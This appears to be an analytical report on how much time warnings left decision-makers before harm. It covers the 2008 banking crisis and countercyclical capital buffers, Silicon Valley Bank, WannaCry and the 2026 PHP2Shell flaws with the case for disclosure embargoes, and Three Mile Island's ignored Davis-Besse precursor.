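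The people who recognised the danger during the build-up mostly lacked the power to act on it. In August 2003 Borio and his BIS colleague William White told a meeting of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that booms in credit and asset prices could threaten the financial system even when inflation was low, but the BIS has no authority over American banks. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, did have that authority, and in June 2005 its staff briefed its interest-rate committee on whether houses were overvalued. In the autumn of 2006 US regulators told banks to check that borrowers could still afford their mortgages once low introductory payments ended, but did not require banks in general to hold more capital. In March 2007 the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, told Congress that the trouble in subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records) seemed likely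 to be contained.

The freezing of the BNP Paribas funds was a different kind of signal, which officials recognised within hours. The European Central Bank lent banks almost 95 billion euros that day. On 17 August the Federal Reserve cut the rate on its emergency loans to banks, and in September it began cutting its main interest rate. That month the Bank of England supported the mortgage lender Northern Rock, whose depositors were queuing to withdraw their savings. In December the Federal Reserve started auctioning loans to banks and supplying dollars to other central banks. In March 2008 it financed JPMorgan Chase's takeover of the investment bank Bear Stearns. On 7 September the US government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which owned or guaranteed about half of the country's mortgages.

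Most of these measures gave banks cash but did little about their losses, which only capital (money put in by shareholders or retained from profits) can absorb. Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson and Bernanke asked congressional leaders for a large rescue fund on 18 September 2008, three days after Lehman failed. The House rejected the first bill, but Congress passed a second on 3 October. On 28 October the Treasury put 125 billion dollars of capital into nine large banks.

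Counting from 9 August 2007, L was 403 days, D was 406 and R was 40, so the usable margin was minus 43 days. If officials had decided on the same measure when Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, and Congress had moved as fast as it later did, the margin would have been more than four months. Congress probably would not have moved that fast, since the House at first refused the money even after Lehman's bankruptcy.

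Major global banks reported write-downs of 1.3 trillion dollars between mid-2007 and the end of 2010, according to *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2011). Average unemployment in the harder-hit rich countries rose from about 5 percent to nearly 9 percent.

Paulson, Bernanke and Timothy Geithner, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2008, all later described such crises as unpredictable. Geithner wrote that crises "cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted". But the credit data had indicated for years that the risk was several times higher than normal. This doesn't contradict the three officials if they meant only that nobody could have named the month or the first bank to fail. A regulator can still decide how much capital banks need without knowing when a crisis will start.

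### The gap in real time

It is harder to say whether a regulator could have relied on the credit-to-GDP gap at the time. In *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, Federal Reserve economists Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) used 63 successive editions of the data to reconstruct the US gap as it would have appeared in each quarter, then compared it with the gap calculated from the full series up to 2010. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself.

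Corrections to the underlying statistics explained little of this. The main cause was the trend. At the end of a series, the filter cannot distinguish a temporary surge in credit from a lasting change, so the trend for earlier quarters shifts as later data come in, and the gap shifts with it. For most of the filtering methods Edge and Meisenzahl tried, the early and final estimates had opposite signs in 25 to 40 percent of quarters. They also tested a rule requiring banks to hold more capital whenever the gap was in the top tenth of its past values. When the early estimate met that condition, the final estimate also met it at most 40 percent of the time.

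Several methods gave such false positives in late 2001 and in the second quarter of 2003. Acting on the 2001 signal would have left American banks up to $58.8 billion short of the required capital under the strictest version of the rule, just as the economy was coming out of a recession. Edge and Meisenzahl estimate that banks might have cut lending substantially, although loan interest rates would have risen only modestly.

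These signals are false positives only when compared with the revised gap. The 2003 signal came four years before the market stress and five before Lehman's failure. An official who acted on it would have been early, but the extra capital might well have helped in 2008.

The BIS economists Drehmann and Yetman reply along similar lines. They accept that the filter has serious flaws, but argue that any measure of excess credit is only an indicator and should be judged by how well it predicts crises. They compared several versions in 41 economies from 1970 to 2017, calculating each quarter's gap only from data up to that quarter. About 30 percent of signals were wrong whichever method they used. The best alternative to the standard gap would have given the right answer in roughly one more quarter per decade, and even the plain five-year change in the credit ratio did almost as well. An earlier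 reply by Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (2014), maintained that the gap should inform supervisors' decisions rather than dictate them.

This does not fully answer the criticism. Quast's *Basel III Credit-to-GDP Gaps and the Origins of Their Unreliability* (2022) studied 43 countries and found that the first estimate of whether credit was above or below trend was later reversed 37 percent of the time. Estimates kept changing for more than three years, well after the usual end-of-series problem should have settled. The gap would have signalled a need for extra capital in Belgium from the mid-1990s to 2005 and in Brazil from 2008 to about 2017, yet later estimates put credit in both countries well below trend. Quast adds that the gap performs well for the United States partly because its designers had American crises in mind. Because of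 this hindsight, the 91 percent in Drehmann's table is an optimistic guide to the gap's future performance.

Recent assessments keep the indicator but try to repair or supplement it. Msiska, Sikhosana and Vermeulen (2026), in *The credit gap as a real-time early warning indicator of financial imbalances*, tested it on the South African data available to policymakers at the time. The one-sided filter picked up 75 percent of turning points in the financial cycle since 1980, though a turning point is a much milder event than a banking crisis. Data revisions mattered more than in the United States. Statisticians later raised their GDP estimates, which lowered the credit-to-GDP ratio by 5 to 10 percentage points.

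Ayvazyan and Yehoue (2025) of the International Monetary Fund report in *Financial Imbalances, Systemic Stress, and Macroprudential Implications* that a composite index tracks the build-up of risk better than the credit gap does. Boum Galiana and Bouvatier (2025) find that adding credit forecasts helps identify the early stages of a boom. The evidence supports looking closely at a banking system when the credit gap is high, but gives much less support to fine adjustments based on the latest quarter's figure.

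### A rule tied to the indicator

After the crisis, the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, turned the gap into part of a rule. The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that banks must build up when credit is growing too fast and may use when losses arrive. Regulators express it as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Under the standard guide the buffer is zero while the gap is below 2 percentage points and reaches its maximum of 2.5 percent at a gap of 10. In between it rises in a straight line:

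buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

The country with a gap of 6 would have a buffer of 1.25 percent, so a bank with 200 billion dollars of risk-weighted assets would need another 2.5 billion in capital. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) treats the guide as a starting point and tells regulators to weigh other evidence, such as asset prices and lending conditions, and to explain their decisions.

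Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase because they need time to retain profits or sell shares. Cuts take effect immediately so that banks can keep lending through a crisis. The notice period makes up most of R. According to Msiska and colleagues, the designers allowed for this by choosing the thresholds so that the gap would cross them at least two to three years before a crisis.

If banks had to be given a full year's notice of higher capital requirements, a regulator who relied on the market stress of August 2007 would have had 37 days to decide on an increase that took effect before Lehman failed. That would also have been a bad time to make banks raise capital. A regulator who relied on the credit signal at the end of 2002 would have had four years and eight months to decide. By the end of 2006, the estimated probability of a crisis had risen from 31 to 51 percent, but the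 regulator would have had only about eight months left.

This calculation assumes that the rule already existed. The Basel Committee published it in December 2010, and countries didn't begin phasing it in until January 2016, at a quarter of its full size. At that pace, a rule published at the end of 2002 would have produced its first small buffers in early 2008, months after the market stress began.

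The buffer might also have been too small. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) cites Bank of England analysis suggesting that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5 percent in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. The guide's maximum is 2.5 percent, although national regulators may go higher.

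The gap is also a poor guide to when banks should be allowed to use the buffer. Drehmann and colleagues found that credit often keeps growing after a crisis has begun, because companies draw on loans banks have already promised them, and falling GDP pushes the credit-to-GDP ratio up further. Credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, react sooner but often give false signals. Regulators therefore need separate indicators for the slow build-up and the sudden stress.

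Many regulators no longer wait for the gap to rise before requiring banks to hold extra capital. By November 2024, at least 17 jurisdictions had adopted, or were introducing, a buffer above zero for ordinary times, with targets between 0.5 and 2 percent. The Basel Committee's reasons include uncertainty in identifying risks and the wish to be ready for shocks unrelated to credit. The Bank of England released its buffer after the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union and again in the COVID-19 pandemic, and could not have built it up in anticipation of either. These jurisdictions now combine some protection at all times with more to be added if the indicators worsen.

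### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had the same two stages over a much shorter period. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of September 2022, its accounts showed losses of about 16 billion dollars on bonds it intended to keep to maturity, roughly equal to its entire capital. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, supervisors had found other problems earlier, issuing six findings about how the bank managed its cash in November 2021, 16 months before it failed. When the bank failed, 31 findings were open, and supervisors had still not completed a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action they had begun drafting in 2022.

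On the afternoon of 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a loss of 1.8 billion dollars on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew 42 billion dollars the next day and asked for about 100 billion more on the morning of 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. The run lasted less than two days, which was too short to raise capital or fix the bank's management. Emergency borrowing from the Federal Reserve also required preparation, because a bank has to pledge securities before it can borrow against them, and Silicon Valley Bank had pledged far too few.

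## WannaCry and the time from disclosed flaw to attack

Announcing a software flaw can help cause an attack, because attackers read the announcement too, just as Silicon Valley Bank's announcement of its losses helped start the run that destroyed it. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other health services in England. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had disclosed and fixed eight weeks earlier.

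### Vulnerabilities, patches and exploits

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as run commands on the machine. The software's maker repairs it by releasing a patch, which is corrected code that each owner has to install. An exploit is a working method of using the vulnerability, usually a program. A vulnerability that attackers use before a patch exists is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to repair it.

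For most owners, the available signal is the patch itself, since it comes with a notice describing the flaw and its severity. R is the time needed to install the patch on every machine, including any testing to check that it doesn't break something else.

### From patch to worm in 59 days

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a serious vulnerability in the part of Windows that computers use to share files. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit for it, reportedly stolen from the US National Security Agency. WannaCry began to spread on 12 May. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and it carried ransomware, which locks a machine so that attackers can demand payment. NotPetya, a more destructive worm that used the same exploit, followed on 27 June.

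| Signal | Date in 2017 | Days before WannaCry | Days before NotPetya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's patch | 14 March | 59 | 105 |
| First alert to English health trusts | 17 March | 56 | 102 |
| Publication of the exploit | 14 April | 28 | 74 |
| Second alert to English health trusts | 28 April | 14 | 60 |
| WannaCry | 12 May | 0 | 46 |

The patch was an earlier but vaguer warning, since most vulnerabilities never lead to a worldwide attack. The danger became much more specific once the exploit was public and anyone could use it. By then, more than half of the time between the patch and WannaCry had passed.

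NotPetya struck 46 days after WannaCry had shown the world what the exploit could do. It still infected many unpatched machines, but it could also spread to patched ones by other routes, so its damage is a poor measure of how many owners had ignored the warning.

### What the health service knew

The National Health Service (NHS) had received warnings long before the patch. According to the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the government wrote to trusts in 2014 saying they needed "robust plans" to move off Windows XP, an old system that Microsoft was ending support for. In July 2016 two official reviews warned that cyber attacks could cut off access to patient records. The Department of Health published its formal response a year later, two months after WannaCry. In October 2016 ransomware led one trust, Northern Lincolnshire and Goole, to cancel 2,800 appointments, and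 WannaCry infected the same trust seven months later.

NHS Digital, the service's technology body, identified the specific danger quickly. It asked trusts to install Microsoft's patch on 17 March, three days after its release, and repeated the request on 28 April. But it had no power to compel them, and the Department had no formal way to check whether they had complied. NHS Digital's security inspections were also voluntary. By the day of the attack, it had inspected 88 of the 236 trusts, and none had passed.

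Trusts had many other requests to handle besides these. NHS Digital issued 39 security alerts between March and May 2017, about three a week. The most important alert was obvious after the attack, but it was harder for a trust's technical staff to identify in March, although NHS Digital had marked it as critical.

WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it locked staff out of devices at 34 NHS trusts and 595 family doctors' practices. Another 46 trusts reported disruption, some because they had shut down email and other systems when no central advice arrived in time. NHS England estimated that the health service cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere, though no organisation reported harm to a patient. On the evening of the attack, a security researcher found and activated a "kill switch" that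 stopped WannaCry from locking more machines.

### Why eight weeks were not enough

Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the March patch worked. Suppose a trust needed 30 days to install the patch everywhere. If it had started on the day of the first alert, it would have finished 26 days before the attack. If it had waited for the exploit to become public, it would have finished two days after the attack, and if it had waited for the second alert, 16 days after.

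For these machines, then, the problem was mainly D. NHS Digital concluded that the trusts with the weakest security were the ones not acting on its advice, and that trusts in general overestimated their readiness. The National Audit Office found no clear relationship between infection and the quality of a trust's leadership, but infected trusts tended to be large. Some trusts told the auditors that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows to maintain.

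National bodies made decisions much faster once the attack had begun. On 12 May they told every provider to confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch or repaired the damage. By the evening of 14 May, 61 days after Microsoft released the patch, only 44 percent of family doctors' practices had installed what they needed, despite a weekend of emergency work.

Windows XP still ran on about 5 percent of NHS devices, including scanners that only their suppliers could update, and Microsoft did not issue a patch for it until after the attack. Replacing such equipment can take years, so the useful warning for these devices was the 2014 letter. Managing the firewalls between trusts and the internet better would have been quicker, and the National Audit Office reports that it would have protected trusts whether or not they had patched. Trusts could also have cut old machines off from the rest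 of the network, although staff would then have had to do some work by hand.

### How the interval has changed

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimates the mean "time to exploit", the number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack on the vulnerability. The mean was 63 days in 2018, close to the interval before WannaCry. By 2024, the first known attack came on average one day before the patch, and the estimate for 2025 is seven days before, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

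The mean time from patch to first attack can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers first use three vulnerabilities 3, 4 and 5 days after the patch and a fourth 40 days before it, the mean is (3 + 4 + 5 − 40) ÷ 4, or −7 days. The fall in the mean from 63 days could reflect faster attacks on vulnerabilities that already have patches, a larger share of zero-days, or both. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) interprets the fall as a sign that attacks before the patch have become routine.

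The mean time to exploit leaves out vulnerabilities that nobody has attacked. Mandiant's annual report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, mostly at organisations that suspected an intrusion, and many of the intrusions were by skilled groups that look for zero-days in network equipment. Software makers and researchers publish tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a year, but Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted only 146 newly disclosed serious vulnerabilities with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Treating every new vulnerability as a sign of imminent attack would therefore produce many false alarms.

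Rapid7 also measured how soon after publication a vulnerability joins the US government's catalogue of those under attack. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5. Attacks may start sooner than this, before officials list the vulnerability. Like Mandiant's measure, this one leaves out vulnerabilities that attackers ignored. Fewer than half of England's family doctors' practices had patched after two months, and an organisation that patches at that pace has a negative margin against most of the vulnerabilities that end up in the catalogue.

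Against a zero-day, M is negative for any owner who relies on the patch alone, however quickly they install it. Only protection already in place, such as keeping a device off the public internet or storing backups where an intruder cannot delete them, can help with the first attack. The patch can still stop later attacks. At least two groups exploited a vulnerability in Microsoft's SharePoint software before Microsoft patched it in July 2025, and Help Net Security reports that three more did so afterwards.

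Defenders now also have less time to respond once attackers are inside a network. In 9 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, one group broke in and passed its access to another, which might then steal data or lock the machines. The median time between break-in and handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software itself. Kutscher therefore advises security teams to treat minor alerts as urgent. Damage can still come later than the handover. In one 2025 case, about 70 minutes passed between the first infection and the second group's first hands-on activity, long enough for someone watching to disconnect the machine.

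### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The recent security emergency in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites, began with bugs that researchers had found in 2024. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts that the bugs were worrying but stayed in the code because nobody could exploit them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) adds that a small team of maintainers knew of the problem. In 2026 the security company Calif, with help from AI models, developed working exploits for two vulnerabilities, which became known as PHP2Shell.

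The signal was therefore available in 2024, but people recognised it only once an exploit existed. The maintainers' choice looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. Old software contains many bugs that nobody knows how to exploit, and the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, has little money and few people.

Calif reported its findings to the Foundation, and months of confidential work followed to get fixes to the largest web hosts. The Foundation released the patches to everyone on 21 October. Word leaked early, but Whittaker judges that the embargo, the agreement to keep the details secret until that date, largely held.

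Amazon detected an attempt to use the vulnerabilities on 17 October, four days before they were disclosed, according to Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Widespread activity began soon after the patches came out, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Between 21 and 28 October, GreyNoise logged 209,276 attempts on its decoy servers, which are left open to attack so that researchers can watch, but confirmed only two successes (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026).

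Attackers had already breached real systems by around 26 October, when the analyst Adrian Sanabria knew only of successful attacks on another researcher's decoys. On 29 October *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) described the findings of the security firm Dream, which had traced 24 compromised firewalls, most of them attacked on 23 and 24 October. Two appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The attackers, whom Dream believes to be Chinese, had picked 240 targets from about 19,000 firewalls and used AI tools. The manufacturer, Palo Alto Networks, confirmed attacks on a small number of customers (Jones, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*).

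If the harm began on 23 October, an ordinary website owner who first heard of the problem from the public patch had two days' warning. The large hosts in the confidential scheme had far more. US federal agencies had a deadline of 29 October, three days after the vulnerabilities entered the government's catalogue and six days after the harm began. That was very demanding by the standards of 2017, but still too late to protect the firewalls.

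The mass hacking of websites that many people expected did not happen in those first days. Arghire (2026) reported on 30 October, in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, that no site running WordPress, a popular publishing system written in PHP, had been hacked, although more than 22.6 million exposed installations of PHP were potentially vulnerable. Some organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, had temporarily limited access to their sites as a precaution. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

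The warning of mass hacking counts as a false alarm if the period ends on 30 October. But the warning prompted owners to patch, so it is hard to say what would have happened without it. The danger also had not passed by then, since another vulnerability reopened the same route in November (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

### Disclosure and delay

A patch can bring an attack forward, because attackers can use it to find the flaw it corrects. In this field, L therefore depends partly on how people give the warning. By contrast, a flood forecast does not bring the rain forward, and reporting a cluster of pneumonia cases does not make the virus spread faster.

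The argument for prompt disclosure is that owners cannot protect themselves against a flaw they have not heard of, while attackers may already know about it. MacDonald (2026), in *Field Notes*, reports that intruders quietly probed servers for 17 days in 2026 before the maker of cPanel, a tool for managing web servers, disclosed the vulnerability they were using. Secrecy did not protect anyone from these intruders, and Mandiant's negative mean suggests that such cases are common among the vulnerabilities attackers care about most.

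The argument for delaying disclosure is that publishing a flaw alerts attackers who did not know about it. On 23 March 2026, researchers published details of a vulnerability in the online shop software Magento, and attacks appeared within hours (MacDonald, 2026, *Magento PolyShell*). The timing does not prove that publication caused the attacks, but it left shop owners almost no time to react. An embargo lets the maker prepare a patch and large operators install it before the details are published.

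As a simplified example, suppose that 100 servers run a faulty program and 60 of them belong to large hosts that can keep a secret. Every owner takes 30 days to patch, and attackers need 5 days after publication to build an exploit. If the finder publishes a patch at once, all 100 servers are open to attack for 25 days, a total of 2,500 server-days. If the finder first gives the large hosts 30 days to patch in confidence, only the other 40 servers are open to attack after publication, a total of 1,000 server-days.

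The danger is that an attacker finds the vulnerability independently. If that happens on day 10 of the embargo and nobody notices, the large hosts are open to attack for 20 days and the others for 50, a total of 3,200 server-days. On these numbers, delay is better if the chance of such a discovery is below about 68 percent. If the large hosts ran only 20 of the 100 servers, that threshold would fall to about 21 percent. An embargo makes most sense when a few operators run most of the machines and can patch them quickly.

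PHP partly fits that description, since large hosts run many sites, but it also runs on routers, firewalls and other devices whose owners may never patch them. Whittaker thinks the embargo probably prevented many break-ins, and that defenders were also lucky because the vulnerabilities were hard to exploit. The low success rate of the attacks supports the second explanation at least as well as the first.

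Members of an embargo must also decide what to do if an attack seems to have started. The software company Chainguard shipped PHP fixes before the agreed date, and its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of exploitation justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that the reports are unconvincing and that Chainguard made the wrong decision. Whether or not those reports were sound, Amazon's detection on 17 October shows that someone was trying to use the vulnerabilities before the embargo ended. But releasing a fix early to one company's customers can alert attackers while everyone else is still waiting for one.

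A finder can choose what to release as well as when, for example by releasing a patch but holding back the exploit. In 2017 the patch for the Windows vulnerability had been public for 31 days, with no worm, when the exploit was published. WannaCry came 28 days later. This is consistent with the idea that a ready-made exploit hastens an attack more than a patch does, although the makers of WannaCry may have started work earlier. In October 2026 Calif and another security company, Trail of Bits, withheld their working exploits, and Sanabria found that the ones in public circulation did not seem to work. We can't tell from either case how long withholding an exploit delays an attack, because attackers' own discoveries stay hidden until they use them.

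## Three Mile Island and the incident that preceded it

On 28 March 1979, much of the reactor core at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, melted. This report uses that date as the onset of harm. Eighteen months earlier, a similar incident had occurred at a plant in Ohio, which escaped damage. At both plants a valve stuck open, the reactor lost water, and the operators cut back the pumps that were replacing it, as their training required. Nobody had told the operators at Three Mile Island about the Ohio incident, even though telling nuclear operators that their instructions are wrong doesn't risk helping attackers, as publishing a software flaw can.

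### A full gauge and an emptying reactor

In this type of reactor, the nuclear fuel heats water that circulates in a closed loop at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps it from boiling. This water heats a second loop, where steam drives a turbine. The fuel must stay under water even after the reactor shuts down, because radioactive material in it keeps producing heat.

A tank called the pressurizer is attached to the first loop. Its lower half holds water and its upper half steam, which acts as a cushion when the water expands or contracts. A relief valve on top opens if the pressure gets too high, and operators can close a second valve, the block valve, if the relief valve fails to shut. No instrument measured the water level around the fuel. Operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer because, according to their manuals, enough water in the tank meant the core was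 covered.

This was wrong if the leak was at the top of the pressurizer. When steam escapes there, the pressure falls until the water around the fuel starts to boil. The pipe leading to the pressurizer dips and rises like the drain under a sink, so the new steam cannot get through and instead pushes water up into the pressurizer. The gauge then reads full while the core is losing water.

The Three Mile Island accident began when the water supply to the second loop failed, probably because of faults in the equipment that purified the water. The first loop heated up and its relief valve opened. The valve then stuck open after the reactor had shut down and the pressure had dropped. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been signalled to close, and the operators believed it was shut.

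Emergency pumps began forcing water into the loop, and the pressurizer gauge went off the top of its scale. Instructors had drilled the operators never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the loop would then lose its cushion of steam. On the training simulator, filling it ended the exercise, according to Devanney, a writer on nuclear power who draws on the two main inquiries into the accident. The operators therefore cut back the emergency pumps. More than two hours passed before anyone closed the block valve.

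### The same sequence at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a new plant near Toledo, Ohio, had a reactor nearly identical to Three Mile Island's, from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. On the evening of 24 September 1977, a false signal closed a valve and cut off water to one of the plant's steam generators, where the first water loop heats the second.

| Step | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
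|---|---|---|
| Reactor power | 9 percent | Nearly full |
| First failure | Water supply to one steam generator | Water supply to the second loop |
| Relief valve | Opened nine times, then stuck open | Opened and stuck open |
| Sign that it was open | No direct indication | A light that showed only the signal to close |
| Pressurizer gauge | Rose nearly to the top | Went off the scale |
| Emergency pumps | Stopped about 6 minutes into the incident | Cut back early in the accident |
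| Block valve closed | After about 23 minutes | After more than two hours |
| Outcome | No damage to the core | Much of the core melted |

About ten minutes into the incident, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, Mike Derivan, realised that the water in the core was boiling and pushing up the level in the tank. He did not know why until he heard that pressure was rising in the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. He concluded that steam was escaping into it and ordered the block valve closed. His crew still did not restart the emergency pumps, although doing so would have made the shutdown quicker and safer.

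Derivan found the leak much sooner than the operators at Three Mile Island did, but he also had more time. His reactor had been running at low power, so it gave off far less heat after shutdown and its water boiled away more slowly.

### Where the warnings stopped

Some people had identified the problem before 1977. Devanney relates that a Belgian engineer, H. Dopchie, wrote to the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1971 about leaks at the top of the pressurizer, and received a polite reply. In August 1974 a relief valve stuck open at Beznau, a Swiss plant with a Westinghouse reactor, and the gauge stayed high as the pressure fell. The operators realized what had happened within three minutes. A reader commenting on Devanney's account, citing one of the inquiries, attributes this to their control room showing the valve's actual position. Westinghouse saw no need to inform the US Nuclear Regulatory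 Commission (NRC), which was about to take over reactor safety.

Before the Three Mile Island accident, relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, including once at Davis-Besse. The Kemeny Commission, which President Jimmy Carter appointed to investigate the accident, found that the company had not told its customers about these failures or used them in training to show operators that a relief valve stuck open is a leak.

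The first written warning after Davis-Besse came from Joe Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, who circulated a memo on 1 November 1977 suggesting guidance for customers on when to stop the emergency pumps. Frank Walters, who worked in the department responsible for training, replied on 10 November that the Davis-Besse operators had acted correctly.

In February 1978, 13 months before the accident, Bert Dunn, who led the company's work on emergency cooling, sent a stronger memo. He wrote that if Davis-Besse had been at full power, it was "quite possible, indeed probable" that the core would have been uncovered. He proposed new wording for the instructions, and a week later his group sent revised emergency procedures for every Babcock & Wilcox plant. Another manager, Bruce Karrasch, thought the matter raised "rather routine issues" and passed it to a subordinate. The warning went no further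 and, in the Kemeny Commission's phrase, "fell between the cracks".

The relief valve at Three Mile Island had itself stuck open about a year before the accident. The plant's owners noticed that the valve's position was hard to see, so they installed an indicator light. The light showed whether the valve had been commanded to open or close, not whether it had moved, and it later misled the operators during the accident.

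Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority power company, independently worked out that a small leak at the top of the pressurizer would make its water level rise while the pressure fell. He pointed out that this could mislead operators into stopping the emergency pumps. Babcock & Wilcox received his report in April 1978, took nine months to answer it and never told its customers about it. The report also reached the NRC. According to Devanney, staff there wrote a memo about it and filed it.

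James Creswell, an NRC inspector in Chicago, repeatedly raised concerns about Davis-Besse with his superiors, without success. He eventually flew to Washington at his own expense and met two of the agency's commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident at Three Mile Island. They thought his case deserved further consideration.

### Eighteen months, lost in deciding

The indicator is a relief valve that sticks open while the pressurizer level rises and the pressure falls. L was 550 days, counted from Davis-Besse. It would be about four years and seven months if counted from Beznau, but that signal was available to Westinghouse and not to the American regulator or Babcock & Wilcox's customers.

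Kelly's memo shows that he had recognized the danger no later than 38 days after the Davis-Besse incident. By February 1978 Dunn had understood it and proposed a remedy, so Turner's idea of an unnoticed incubation period does not fit. Babcock & Wilcox had still not decided to send out the new instructions when the Three Mile Island accident happened. D therefore took up all 550 days, and M was negative by however long R would have been.

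R was short because the remedy was a change of instructions, which Dunn's group took about a week to draft. Davis-Besse's owner amended its own emergency procedure to tell operators to check for a leak from the pressurizer before stopping the pumps, but other plants did not learn of the change.

Suppose that printing the instructions, sending them out and retraining operators would have taken 90 days. If Babcock & Wilcox had approved Dunn's draft at the end of February 1978, D would have been 157 days:

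M = 550 − 157 − 90 = 303 days

Even if the response time R had been a full year, long enough to correct the simulator as well, 28 days would have remained before the accident. If the company had waited to act until it replied to Michelson in January 1979, a 90-day response would have ended around the time of the accident or after it. After Creswell's meeting, there was time only for an urgent message to control rooms.

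### Could the warning have prevented the accident?

The Kemeny Commission wrote that Dunn's warning, "if heeded, could have prevented the accident". It made a stronger claim only about a whole list of failures, including the water-purifying equipment and the misleading light. If all of these had received timely attention, it wrote, the accident "probably" would not have happened.

The argument for the Commission's view is that Dunn's instructions addressed the decision that caused the damage. If the operators had left the emergency pumps running, the stuck valve would have been a minor event. Derivan agrees, but he disputes that the operators were to blame. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, he points out that about a dozen operators at two plants made the same choice, and that the company could fail a trainee for choosing otherwise.

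Derivan also thinks Babcock & Wilcox did not understand its own warning. Kelly's memo did not mention that boiling had driven the level up, and Walters assumed in his reply that level and pressure would fall together. Without that explanation, operators would have been told to distrust a gauge they had always relied on. But Michelson's report explained the physics, so from April 1978 the company had both the explanation and a draft procedure.

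It is less certain that a notice would have changed what people did at Three Mile Island. The Kemeny Commission found that the plant's reports from other plants were screened by analysts without nuclear backgrounds, and that a report could take months to reach the training department and then wait months more. Operators had one two-hour class a year on what had happened elsewhere. The plant's owner had also misread a 1978 Babcock & Wilcox analysis of a small leak and put the mistake into its emergency procedure. Even when procedures were correct, operators did not always follow them. They were required to close the block valve if the pipe beyond the relief valve was hotter than 130°F, but they had left it open for weeks while the pipe was well above that temperature.

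There were also many other incident reports to read. Davis-Besse alone had filed about 110 in 1977 by mid-December, judging by their serial numbers. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists the most serious incidents since 1969, scored by how close each came to damaging a core. Of the 36 that happened before the accident at Three Mile Island, 29 have a higher score than the Davis-Besse incident of September 1977. Eight of those 29 happened in the 18 months between the two events. One of the eight, a failure of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California in March 1978, has a score 300 times as high as the Davis-Besse incident.

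The NRC calculated these scores after the accident, and it acknowledges that the simpler methods it used until 1992 may have overstated some risks. Still, a regulator working down such a list in 1978 would have had good reason to look at other incidents first. This excuses the NRC more than Babcock & Wilcox, whose managers did not have to search for the incident that mattered because Dunn had already identified it.

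The Commission therefore seems right to say "could". A mandatory change to the emergency procedure, together with Michelson's explanation and practice on a corrected simulator, would probably have kept the pumps running. A notice sent to the plant only for information might well not have been dealt with by 28 March.

### Turning an incident into a probability

In 1978, a committee reviewing the NRC's risk assessment methods recommended that precursors be analysed as they appeared. After the accident, the Rogovin report, from the NRC's special inquiry, called for a systematic review of operating experience across the industry. The NRC responded to both with the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which still runs.

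Its analysts use a computer model of each plant that lists the combinations of failures that could damage the core and the probability of each failure. To score an incident, they set the probability of the failures that occurred to 1 and leave the others at their usual values. The result is the conditional probability of core damage, which is the chance that the incident would have damaged the core given what had already failed.

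Suppose that a storm cuts off a plant's outside electricity, and that the core will be damaged only if both emergency diesel generators fail and nobody restores power in time. Each generator fails one time in 50, and attempts to restore power fail one time in 20. The conditional probability of core damage is

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00002

or one in 50,000. If one generator was already broken when the storm came, its 0.02 becomes 1 and the result rises to 0.001, or one in 1,000.

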